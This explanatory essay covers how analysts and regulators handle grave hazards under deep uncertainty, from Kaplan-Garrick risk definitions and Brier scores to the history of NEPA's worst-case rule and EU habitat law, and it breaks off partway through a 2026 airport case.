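# Estimating serious hazards under deep uncertainty and expert disagreement

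## What makes uncertainty about a hazard deep?

Car crashes happen often, and police forces and insurers keep records of them. An insurer cannot tell which of its customers will crash next year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will, and it can use the next year's claims to correct a wrong estimate. The engineers who assessed the first nuclear power stations had no such record, because no station of the kind had ever run. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) recounts that some of the parts were new, and that the best experience available came from similar parts in the reactors of the US Navy's early submarines. How well a submarine's record applies to a power station is a matter of judgment, and two competent engineers can judge it differently.

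Many decisions in environmental and technology policy are more like the power station example than the car example. An agency may have to rule on a project that might poison an aquifer, or a company may have to decide whether to release an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. The possible harm is grave, no accepted model gives its probability, and qualified people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Decision scientists call this condition deep uncertainty. The ideas needed to describe it come mainly from nuclear engineering, economics and weather forecasting, and some of the terms these fields use conflict.

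### Hazard and risk

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", which mean much the same in everyday speech, and most later risk analysis builds on its version. A hazard is a source of danger, whatever its probability. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

To state a risk, on their account, an analyst answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would follow if it did? Each scenario gets one line with three entries, and the risk is the whole list:

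R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. In a footnote they define a hazard the same way with the middle entry left out, as a list of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ). This is a handy way to think about the hard cases. Analysts can often describe what might go wrong and how bad it would be, and then have no agreed figure for the middle column.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. They preferred to say probability *and* consequence, and to draw risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. In one of their examples, a thousand-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, the chance that at least one person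 receives the smallest dose considered is about 1 in 85,000. The chance that a thousand people each receive a million times that dose is about 4 in a billion. An average over all the outcomes would not show these two chances separately.

### Chance and ignorance

The likelihood of a hazard can be uncertain in two ways, which Paté-Cornell illustrates with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six, and only the result of the next throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the system itself. If the die may be loaded and no one has checked, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about the system. A thousand test throws would reveal a loaded die, but they would not make the next throw of a fair die more predictable.

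Environmental cases usually contain both. People differ in how much well water they drink, and a survey can measure that variation. Whether a trace of a chemical in the water causes cancer at all may depend on which biological model is right. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) therefore calls for a mix of statistical analysis and expert judgment in most environmental decisions.

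Kaplan and Garrick handled the mixture by giving the two ideas separate names. A *frequency* is how often an event would occur in repeated trials. A *probability* is a degree of confidence, which can apply to anything, including a frequency no one has measured. The probability of an accident next year is then the average of the possible frequencies, each weighted by one's confidence in it.

Two imaginary plants show why the distinction matters. Long experience has established that plant A has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation. Plant B is new. Its engineers give 10 chances in 11 that its design is sound, with an accident once in 10,000 years, and 1 chance in 11 that it has a flaw, with an accident once in 100 years. The probability for plant B next year is

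(10/11 × 1/10,000) + (1/11 × 1/100) = 1/1,000,

exactly the same as for plant A. Now let a hundred years pass without an accident at either plant. For plant A nothing changes. For plant B the quiet century is evidence against the flaw, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, cuts the chance of a flaw from 9% to under 4% and the yearly accident probability to about 1 in 2,200. A single accident in the first year would have pushed it sharply the other way. So a figure of 1 in 1,000 can rest on solid experience or on a guess about a design, and the number alone does not distinguish them.

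### From Knight to deep uncertainty

The idea that some uncertainty resists measurement is older than nuclear power. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. He wanted to explain why profit exists. Firms can plan for a known chance as they plan for any other cost, so in a perfectly competitive market a known chance leaves no profit behind. Only the unmeasurable kind can do that. Knight thought the two so different that a measurable uncertainty was in effect no uncertainty at all. (His "risk" is much narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's, which takes in doubtful probabilities as well as firm ones.)

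Kaplan and Garrick would have said that probability can express any uncertainty. In their view, a lack of data is exactly when probabilities are needed, since anyone can compare a doubtful event with a draw from a basket of numbered tickets and say which seems more likely. They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical risks. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but it gives little help to an official whose advisers have read the same file and reached estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. Each adviser's training, favourite analogies and trust in a particular method also count as evidence for this purpose, and no two advisers share all of it.

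The working definition of deep uncertainty avoids this dispute. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation call uncertainty deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. Each party may still have a probability in mind, but they lack one that all of them have reason to accept. Uncertainty can therefore be deep for one group and not for another, and it can become shallower as evidence comes in.

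"Do not know" and "do not agree" are separate conditions, and either can hold without the other.

Advanced AI is a good example of a missing model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point to the shortage of historical data and to the way developers make these systems. An aircraft engineer knows what each part is for and can work out how the failure of one would affect the rest. AI developers instead fit billions or trillions of free variables to data, which leaves them without a blueprint from which anyone could derive the system's behaviour. They can test what a system is able to do, but such tests measure only the source of danger, not who would misuse the system, against what target and with what success. The uncertainty would be just as deep if every expert in the field agreed with this description. Touzet and colleagues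 still want developers to write out the steps from hazard to harm and estimate each one.

Some scenarios are missing from an analysis because no one has thought of them. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, the US government's 1975 analysis of nuclear accidents, asked why it should be trusted when the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and estimating its frequency like that of any other scenario, using the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. This works well for an old industry. Suppose that unforeseen failures occurred on average once in 100 years of operation. An industry with 1,000 plant-years of operation would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having seen none, so its analysts could practically rule out that rate. A technology with five years of operation would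 have a 95% chance of having seen none, so its clean record would be almost no evidence against that rate. Kaplan and Garrick answered that whatever one builds instead of a reactor has an incomplete list too. That is fair, but the list is less complete for a new technology than for one with a century of accidents on file.

Experts can disagree even when they have plenty of models. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes an agency that has a few scientific studies of an environmental effect, with strongly divergent results. For example, one team might put the chance that a pollutant reaches a town's wells at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, each with a complete model of the groundwater and a narrow margin of error. The agency would have no accepted way to choose between the two models. Legal Planet suggests that it present results for a range of plausible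 scenarios. The agency could also report a probability interval, which gives a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Similarly, doctors have good data on most diseases, but Paté-Cornell notes that several of them may judge the same patient's risk differently from the same symptoms.

The two conditions often occur together, because people without a model rely on analogies, and different people choose different ones. It still helps to know which condition is present, because two groundwater teams with different models can compare assumptions and perhaps find the one that explains their disagreement. If no model exists, there may be nothing to compare, and even agreement among experts is weak evidence, because they may all have read the same few papers.

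### How much analysis a hazard can bear

Analysts can assess a hazard without a full calculation. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sets out six levels at which they can treat uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies these levels to an imaginary ammonia tank near a town, using invented figures.

| Level | What the analyst provides | The ammonia tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, by name | Ammonia could escape and reach the town. |
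| 1 | The worst case | The whole tank empties at once on a still night and kills 2,000 people. |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The largest pipe breaks and 200 people die. |
| 3 | A best estimate | An accident with 100 or more deaths happens about once in 100,000 years. |
| 4 | One probability distribution | The yearly chance of 10 or more deaths is 1 in 2,000; of 100 or more, 1 in 20,000. |
| 5 | A distribution with its own uncertainty | For 100 or more deaths, the middle estimate is once in 100,000 years, with 90% confidence that the true rate is below once in 10,000. |

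The lower levels are often enough. If a cheap valve removes the danger, identifying the hazard is enough to justify installing it. A worst case helps when knowing the maximum loss is enough to make the decision, but one can nearly always imagine a worse case, for example by adding a festival in the town that night. Plausible upper bounds avoid this problem, and engineers rely on them heavily. They are poor for comparing options, though, because one team's bound may be far more cautious than another's, so the option with the higher bound may have the lower average loss.

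Levels 3 to 5 need probabilities. The best estimate for the tank, once in 100,000 years, is one-fifth of the level 4 figure of 1 in 20,000, though both come from the same beliefs. The best estimate is the middle of the range of possible rates, while the level 4 figure is their average. A small chance that the true rate is very high raises the average. When experts disagree widely, the gap can be much larger, so an analyst who reports only a best estimate may leave out most of the risk. Level 5 keeps chance and ignorance separate and corresponds to Kaplan and Garrick's final definition of risk, which uses a family of curves instead of a single curve.

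An analyst can produce a level 5 answer even for a deeply uncertain hazard, because the arithmetic works with any inputs. But the spread of the curves covers only the doubts the analyst included, and other experts who reject the underlying model will also reject the spread.

### Calibrated and informative

When people state probabilities without a firm model, we want a way to test them. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

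A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose that 10 of a region's 100 storage tanks will leak in the coming decade. A forecaster who knows only this base rate and gives every tank a 10% chance of leaking is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help an inspector decide which tanks to visit. A second forecaster, who also considers the tanks' ages, gives 40% to the 20 oldest, of which 8 leak, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 leak. His forecasts are just as well calibrated, but far more useful to the inspector because they show which tanks are more likely to leak.

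The Brier score, which the US meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The base-rate forecaster gets

(10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09,

and the forecaster who looks at age gets

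(8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.975² + 78 × 0.025²) / 100 = 0.0675.

For calibrated forecasters, the gain over the base rate, here 0.0225, equals the variance of their forecasts, which measures how far the forecasts are from their average. Forecasts that are far from the average but poorly calibrated can score worse than the base rate. A third forecaster who picks out the same 20 tanks but gives them 90%, and the rest 1%, scores about 0.118. This is worse than the score of the forecaster who knows only the base rate, even though he knows which tanks are dangerous.

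The Brier score quickly separates good forecasters from bad ones when the question is about leaking tanks, but it hardly works for rare disasters. If the true probability of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, the hundredfold error worsens her score by less than 0.0001 on average. Detecting the error by counting events would take hundreds of comparable cases, and for a first-of-its-kind technology there may be only one. At most, we can directly check how the same experts do on other questions whose answers are known.

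Environmental agencies and AI developers have to deal with such hazards anyway, which raises three questions. How do they handle these hazards now, under the laws and policies that bind them? Can any method produce calibrated probabilities when the events are too rare to test them against? And how should a decision-maker act if the honest range still runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000?

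## What must an environmental review say about a serious harm it cannot quantify?

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects such as a dam, a coal lease or a port permit before deciding on them. If a major action would significantly affect the environment, the agency must write a detailed report called an environmental impact statement (EIS). NEPA leaves the decision to the agency, which may still go ahead with an action after honestly studying the harm it would cause.

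The original act had no instructions for cases where nobody knows how large or how likely a harm is, and judges were the first to address the gap. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the Atomic Energy Commission that it did not have to foresee the unforeseeable, but that it could not skip the statement on its breeder reactor programme just because writing one would involve forecasting. Lawyers call this standard the "rule of reason". It sensibly requires an honest attempt at a forecast, but it gives little help to an official whose attempt has failed.

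### The worst-case rule of 1978

The Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office that NEPA created, tried to fill this hole in 1978 with a regulation that bound every federal agency. Lawyers know it by its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, 40 CFR 1502.22. An agency that found a gap in its knowledge of a significant harm had to take up to four steps:

1. State openly that the information is missing.
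2. If the information is essential to a choice among the alternatives, and the cost of getting it is not "exorbitant", get it and put it in the EIS.
3. If the cost is exorbitant, or if the information is important and nobody knows how to get it, weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If the project is to go ahead anyway, include a worst-case analysis and an indication of how probable or improbable the worst case is.

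The council's 1981 guidance gave the example of an agency that does not know how many young fish a power station's cooling system will suck in. That agency must consider the possibility that the whole local fishery will be lost. It should also describe some less drastic outcomes that are more likely.

The rule required full answers to two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions: what can happen, and what would follow. It required only an "indication" of the third, how likely it is. That word seems to allow a phrase like "very unlikely" where no one could defend a number.

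Yost (1983), the rule's lead drafter, explained in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* why the rule was aimed at improbable events. If a nuclear plant had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, no sensible person would build it, and no special analysis would be needed. But people also don't build nuclear plants in the middle of San Francisco, because of an accident that would probably never happen. Yost wanted agencies to study such events professionally before acting.

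### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

McChesney (1983) noted that the first appeals court to interpret the rule did so in a case about an oil port. In 1980 the Army Corps of Engineers issued permits for a terminal inside Galveston Bay, the largest estuary in Texas. Tankers averaging 50,000 tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay. The new terminal would take supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. Fish that support 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry spend part of their lives in those waters.

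The Corps had analysed oil spills in its EIS and found that the project would not raise the probability of a major spill, partly because fewer ships would be needed for the same amount of oil. Its model of how oil spreads covered only an average spill, for 24 hours. From this the Corps concluded that any substantial spill might do severe local damage but would have a minor effect on the bay. The Sierra Club wanted the Corps to describe what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo. All the parties agreed that no existing method could track such a spill beyond the first day.

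The trial judge thought the analysis would be guesswork and add nothing. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit overturned that ruling for two reasons that also matter for projects other than oil ports.

The Corps had argued that it need not analyse a remote event. The appeals judges replied that the rule applied however remote the event was. An agency had to describe the worst case and then say how improbable it was. The official who decided on the permit could give the event little weight because it was improbable, but the agency could not leave it out of the document for that reason.

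The trial judge had also demanded an accurate method. The Fifth Circuit thought this demand made the worst-case rule useless, since the rule applied only where no accurate method was available. A worst-case analysis could start from the 24-hour model and extend it using what was known about the bay's tides and currents. The analysis needed a base of real information, but the projection beyond that base did not have to meet the same standard as the rest of the EIS.

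Under the ruling, the Corps could still issue permits for the port once it had disclosed and considered the worst case. The judges found a second fault in the EIS, which shows why they were suspicious of claims of ignorance. The Corps had used tonnage forecasts to count the economic benefits of the extra bulk cargo that a deeper channel would bring. But it declined to estimate how much more likely the ships carrying that cargo would make a collision and a spill, because it did not know how many ships there would be. The judges pointed out that the Corps could have worked out the number of ships from its own forecasts with simple arithmetic.

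### Why the council repealed it

By 1983 agencies were complaining, and the council proposed guidance that would have excused them from analysing extremely unlikely effects. Yost's article was a reply to that draft. Critics said the guidance would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the council withdrew it in February 1984. The council then asked the public five questions about the rule, received 161 responses, and in August 1985 proposed to drop worst-case analysis altogether.

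The council gave its reasons in the Federal Register (1985). One was that a worst case has no natural limit, an objection Paté-Cornell later raised in engineering. The psychologist Paul Slovic, an authority on risk perception, had written to the council that the requirement had no discernible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty, and that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The council also thought that litigation over the rule was forcing agencies to spend time on documents that no decision-maker found useful.

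Its main example was a dispute over herbicides that the Bureau of Land Management sprayed on federal forests in Oregon. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ordered the bureau to write a worst-case analysis that assumed the chemicals cause cancer. The bureau protested that no credible data showed cancer at any dose. But Masterman (1989) explained in *Worst Case Analysis* that there were no conclusive data on a safe dose either. The bureau concluded that there was no harm to analyse, while the court concluded from much the same lack of evidence that harm was still possible.

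The court's approach was less odd than the council made it sound, because after assuming the worst, the bureau was also supposed to say how likely it was. It could have written that cancer was very unlikely. The council's objection is more convincing when applied to this estimate of likelihood. If there are no data on whether a chemical causes cancer at forest doses, the estimate may be as much a guess as the worst case itself, and readers are likely to remember the mention of cancer better than the statement that it is unlikely.

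The rule's burden was a weaker argument for repeal. Yost had counted fewer than 500 projects a year that needed an EIS, of which only a small proportion came under the rule, and fewer than five published court decisions on worst-case analysis in four years. He also pointed to the nuclear regulators, who had long treated the most serious class of reactor accident as too improbable to consider. They began to require the analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and after the new rule took effect. In this one case, experts had been wrong about which catastrophes they could safely ignore.

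Masterman, a former government lawyer who supported the repeal, argued that if the law prescribes one technique, agencies will put their effort into it and may neglect better ones, such as a full risk assessment. This seems right, but it is a reason to allow alternatives to a worst-case analysis, which the council could have done while still requiring agencies to analyse the gravest outcome in some way.

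### Four disclosures and a clause about catastrophes

The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (1986) on 25 April 1986. It kept the first two steps of the old rule, so agencies still had to admit gaps and to fill the essential ones unless the cost was exorbitant. It removed the other two. Where an agency could not get the information, it now had to include four things in the EIS:

1. a statement that the information is incomplete or unavailable;
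2. an explanation of why the information matters for judging the harm;
3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept.

These duties covered only "reasonably foreseeable" harms. The council defined that phrase to include low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis "is supported by credible scientific evidence, is not based on pure conjecture", and stays within the rule of reason. A loss of cargo like the one in Galveston Bay would almost certainly have met this definition. The council had written in 1985 that its proposal was consistent with *Sigler*.

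Some commenters asked the council to define "credible", and others asked it to require a formal risk assessment. The council refused both requests because agencies deal with too many kinds of missing information for one method to suit them all. It also refused a request to keep requiring agencies to state how probable each harm is, but it said they were free to include probabilities and encouraged them to do so when the figures were relatively reliable.

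Two ports could have the same worst case, a total loss of cargo, while the agency's engineers privately put the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year at the first and 1 in 100,000 at the second. Over 40 years of operation, that is about a 4% chance at the first port and 0.04% at the second. The 1978 rule would have required the two statements to differ at least in their wording. Under the 1986 rule, both could describe the spill, evaluate the damage by accepted methods and leave out any figure for the spill's likelihood, perhaps on the ground that the figure was unreliable. The public would then read two nearly identical documents about risks that differ by a factor of a hundred.

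### The gap

Fogleman identified a larger problem in *Worst Case Analyses*, an article published the year after the repeal. The new rule let an agency evaluate only the evidence that the agency considered credible. If it found none credible, it could comply by saying that information was missing and why it would have been relevant, without discussing the harm further.

In 1985 the council described scientific credibility as the threshold for the whole duty. A commenter objected that missing information should trigger the duty and that credibility was only a standard for the analysis that followed. The council agreed, and it told critics that the new rule would not let reluctant agencies escape the duty. This may be correct for ordinary harms. For catastrophes, the distinction between the trigger and the standard makes little difference, because the definition of "reasonably foreseeable" includes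 the credibility test. A catastrophe that fails the test is not reasonably foreseeable, so the agency has no duty to evaluate it.

Credible evidence about a rare catastrophe tends to be scarcest where the technology is new and the uncertainty is deepest. An agency can easily find evidence about tanker spills, because tankers have sunk before and people know how oil behaves. A new chemical or a new kind of reactor has no accident record and perhaps only a few studies. Nobody can tell whether its worst outcomes are more or less likely than a tanker spill, which makes them easier to leave out of a review. An agency that would prefer not to discuss a hazard also has little reason to pay for the research that would make it credible.

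Two features of the rule narrowed this gap. Agencies still had to obtain essential information if they could do so at a tolerable cost. And "theoretical approaches" counted as credible, so a hazard with a sound physical or biological model did not need a history of accidents. The gap remained for hazards that had no accepted model and that nobody could study in time. The 1978 rule had required agencies to describe what such a hazard might do, although some of what they wrote would be guesswork, as the bureau said of the herbicides.

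### The Supreme Court agrees

The Ninth Circuit kept ordering worst-case analyses after the repeal. It held that the old rule had only written down what earlier court decisions on NEPA already required, so the council could not abolish the requirement. *Sigler* gave this holding some support, because the court in that case had said the regulation codified existing principles.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that agencies do not have to write a worst-case analysis. The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort in Washington State. The state's game department feared that development around the resort could halve a large herd of mule deer, while the Forest Service expected a much smaller loss. The Ninth Circuit told the Forest Service to write a worst-case analysis if it could not get better information. The justices rejected that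 requirement because earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects under uncertainty but had never required this method, and the council had good reasons for replacing it.

The opinion is also unusually blunt about how little NEPA demands of the final decision. After a proper study, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose 15%, 50% or all of the deer. No version of the worst-case rule would have stopped the project, so the argument over the rule had always been about what the public and the officials would know when a project went ahead.

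### From one rule to many

The 1986 wording lasted until 2020, when the council moved the rule to section 1502.21. The council kept the clause on catastrophes but changed the limit on research costs from "exorbitant" to "unreasonable", which made it easier for an agency to decline a study.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that the council had relied on for its power to bind other agencies. The council concluded that it might have no such power without the order, and in February it issued an interim rule removing all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the interim rule without changes on 8 January 2026. The council had received about 108,000 submissions, about 90,000 of them form letters.

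The statute, which Congress amended in 2023, still binds every agency. Agencies must now ensure the scientific integrity of their environmental documents and use reliable data. Under the amendments, an agency deciding what level of review a project needs does not have to undertake new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and time are not unreasonable. This provision resembles the second step of the 1978 rule, but it sets a lower limit on cost and applies only to that decision. The statute contains nothing like the four disclosures and has no clause about catastrophes.

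It does, however, require agencies to cover the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of their projects, and it does not define the phrase. This reopens the question that the council settled in 1986. Under the withdrawn guidance of 1983, the phrase excluded effects of extremely low probability. Masterman, who did not favor worst-case analysis, thought this interpretation was mistaken because courts had already treated some improbable but severe effects as reasonably foreseeable. An agency could defend either interpretation today, and judges have given agencies more deference on such points since the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision of May 2025.

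Each agency now sets its own detailed rules, and the agencies in the three disputes above have done so differently. In July 2025 the Army Corps of Engineers, which had permitted the Galveston port, removed its general NEPA regulation and published new procedures for permits. The Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, revised its regulation and issued a handbook. The Department of Agriculture, which runs the Forest Service, published a single interim rule for both. Each may keep, reword or omit the 1986 clause, and no general regulation requires them to agree. A tanker port, a herbicide programme and a ski resort could therefore fall under three different standards for an improbable disaster. A handbook is usually easier to change than a regulation and harder to enforce in court.

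### The European comparison

The European Union has two rules that bear on the problem, and they work in very different ways.

The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, whose current version dates from 2011 with major amendments in 2014, is a disclosure law like NEPA. The developer of a large project must submit a report describing the project's likely significant effects. The report must explain any difficulties in compiling the information, such as a lack of knowledge, and the main uncertainties. It must also describe the harm expected from the project's vulnerability to relevant major accidents or disasters. The directive does not require a worst case or a probability. The authority must take the report into account and give reasons for its decision, but it may approve a project whose effects are uncertain.

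The Habitats Directive of 1992 is stricter, though it applies only to projects that may affect a protected natural site. The leading case concerned the Wadden Sea, a shallow coastal sea in the northern Netherlands, where boats dredged for cockles under annual licences. Conservation groups argued that the dredging damaged the seabed and took food from wild birds. In the *Waddenzee* judgment of 2004, the EU's Court of Justice read the directive in light of the precautionary principle and set out two tests. The authorities must assess a project unless objective information rules out a significant effect on the site. They may then approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will leave the site's integrity unharmed.

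So the Habitats Directive imposes a burden of proof that reverses the effect of missing evidence. Under the American rule of 1986, an agency that found no credible evidence of a catastrophe could leave it out of its review and go ahead, whereas under *Waddenzee* a lack of evidence about a plausible harm to the site is itself a reason to refuse a permit. Later judgments make this explicit by requiring the assessment to have no gaps and to reach complete, precise and definitive findings. This gives a developer near a protected site a reason to pay for research, because it cannot get a permit until someone resolves the doubt.

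The two approaches overlap, since both need someone to judge the quality of the evidence. Under *Waddenzee*, doubt must be scientific and reasonable, so an opponent cannot block a project with pure conjecture, just as an American opponent cannot force an agency to analyse pure conjecture. European authorities may still approve a harmful project if no alternative exists, the public interest is overriding, and they compensate for the damage to the network of protected sites.

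A burden of proof can stop a useful project because of a harm that would never have occurred, and for some hazards no amount of research can meet it. The judgment gives no figure for how small a chance of harm must be before doubt about it stops being reasonable. Suppose one competent team puts the chance that a project will ruin a protected marsh at 1 in 10, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The first team's work alone is probably enough to block the project. If both teams say 1 in 1,000, it is much less clear whether the remaining doubt is enough. If any doubt at all were enough, hardly any ship could pass near a protected estuary, because no one can prove that a given ship will not sink there.

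## What happens when experts disagree in their comments on an environmental review?

If the two marsh teams worked in the United States, they might never meet. Their disagreement would probably reach the agency as two letters among hundreds about a draft EIS. From 1979 until 2025, federal reviews followed much the same steps. The agency published a draft, gave other agencies, outside scientists and the public at least 45 days to comment, and answered the comments in the final EIS. The U.S. Supreme Court described a typical case in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The federal board that approves new railways published a draft EIS for an 88-mile line that would carry oil in Utah, held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Ten months after the draft, it published a final EIS of more than 3,600 pages.

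### The duty to answer a critic

The old regulations addressed expert disagreement by requiring the final EIS to discuss "any responsible opposing view" that the draft had not adequately covered, and to give the agency's response. The agency could change the project, study another alternative, improve its analysis or correct an error. It could also explain, with reasons or sources, why the comment needed no further response.

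A critic could use this provision to get a neglected study into the public record, next to the agency's own work. But the agency did not have to estimate the probability that the critic was right. If its staff put the chance of a hazard at 1 in 1,000 and a university hydrologist submitted a comment putting it at 1 in 10, the agency could print both figures, explain why it preferred its own, and proceed as though the chance were 1 in 1,000.

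The council rescinded the provision along with its other regulations in 2025. Under the statute, the lead agency must still consult any federal agency with legal authority over the effects or special expertise in them, and make those agencies' comments public. Since 2023 it has also had to request public comment when it announces that it will write an EIS. The statute does not require the agency to publish a draft or to answer a dissenting scientist, so those duties now depend mostly on each agency's own procedures.

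The Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on agency decisions, also lets courts set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency that ignores a serious objection may struggle to show that it had good reasons. How much this helps the critic depends on how closely judges examine the decision.

### A dam and two biologists

The main precedent on conflicting experts concerns a dam on Elk Creek, in the basin of Oregon's Rogue River, one of the country's best fishing rivers. The Army Corps of Engineers finished its environmental review in 1980 and predicted no major effect on fish production. In 1985 two biologists at the state's wildlife department wrote an internal memo that suggested otherwise, drawing on a draft study of a dam completed elsewhere in the basin in 1977. They estimated that 60 to 80% fewer young spring salmon would survive if the river warmed by one degree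 Celsius in January. They also suspected that the older dam had contributed to a disease outbreak in which 76% of one year's autumn salmon died before spawning.

Opponents of the dam sued, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the Corps to write a new supplement to its EIS because the memo was "probably accurate". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a court would have found the other side more persuasive.

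The Corps had earned some of this trust. It accepted the biologists' reasoning about warm water but calculated that the new dam would usually leave the river's temperature unchanged or lower it. In the year it studied, it found warming only in July, August and December, and never more than 0.6 degrees. State scientists had meanwhile lowered their estimate of the loss that one degree of warming would cause, to between 30 and 40%. The Corps also hired two outside experts to check the draft study. One found statistical errors and too much speculation. The other was more positive but doubted that comparing the years before and after the older dam was built could give a conclusive answer.

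The justices also had weaker reasons for discounting the memo. The biologists who wrote it had not promptly sent it to the Corps or persuaded their own department to give up its neutral position on the dam. These facts may show how confident the biologists were, but they have little to do with how many salmon would die. Scientists in a neutral department can have many reasons for keeping a memo internal.

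The Supreme Court still required the agency to take a hard look at the new evidence, and judges to check that it had done so. The Corps could meet that requirement and win with a conclusion that the justices themselves called "perhaps disputable". The Corps never finished the dam, so nobody learned whose forecast was better. In 2008 it cut a gap through the partly built wall to let fish pass.

### Assuming that nothing will leak

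*Marsh* relied in part on an earlier case about nuclear waste, where the evidence was much thinner. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed a figure for the environmental effect of permanently storing a power plant's waste, but no permanent storage site existed. The Commission told its licensing boards to assume that nothing would ever escape from such a site once it was sealed. The boards could not revisit this assumption when deciding on individual plants.

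The Commission acknowledged that water might enter the store after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging, dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface. Its staff estimated that a large enough meteor would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, and that a geological fault would break through one candidate area in New Mexico once in 25 billion years. The Commission called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

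An appeals court rejected the rule because it prevented these doubts from affecting any licence. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). Agencies already had to disclose uncertainties in an EIS, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) noted, and the justices found that the Commission had disclosed these. They also noted that the Commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and had overestimated other releases, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gas in the fuel would escape before the store was sealed. They added that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

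The zero was a best estimate, like the one for the ammonia tank, so it left out the small chance of a severe leak. An overestimate elsewhere may offset this omission in a total, as the justices accepted. However, gas that escapes in the first 20 years and waste that seeps into groundwater thousands of years later would harm different people.

Deference is understandable, because judges are not geologists and the Commission had held long hearings on the subject. But at the frontier of science, there is the least evidence that an agency's experts are more reliable than their critics. The rule therefore gives the agency the most freedom on the questions where its expertise has been tested least.

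### Deference since 2025

*Seven County* extended this attitude to almost the whole review. The case was about scope, because the railway board had declined to analyse fully the oil wells and refineries that the proposed line would serve. The majority ruled for the board and told judges to defer to an agency's choices about which effects are significant, how far to trace them and how much detail to give, so long as the choices "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". It also held that a faulty EIS does not necessarily cancel a project's approval. A court needs some reason to think that a better EIS might have led the agency to refuse the project.

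Critics of a hazard estimate must now show that the agency treated their evidence unreasonably, and perhaps also that proper treatment could have changed the decision. The second may be harder to show, because NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, an analysis from Columbia Law School's climate law centre, argues for a narrower reading of the ruling, under which a court can still intervene when an agency misses something major. Agencies already won most NEPA cases, the board had no power over the wells or refineries, and the majority called the question "not close". This reading is plausible, but early signs favour the agencies.

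One of these signs is the D.C. Circuit's *Save the Sound v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), a July ruling on a longer runway and new terminal at the airport in New Haven, Connecticut. The dispute was over a passenger forecast, not accident risk. The aviation agency predicted that boardings would grow from about 350,000 in 2022 to more than 1.2 million in 2031 whether or not the airport expanded. It therefore expected the expansion to mean fuller planes, fewer flights and less pollution. Opponents expected a longer runway to attract more passengers. The Environmental Protection Agency asked for more detail on the projections, and the aviation agency added almost ten pages of small print.

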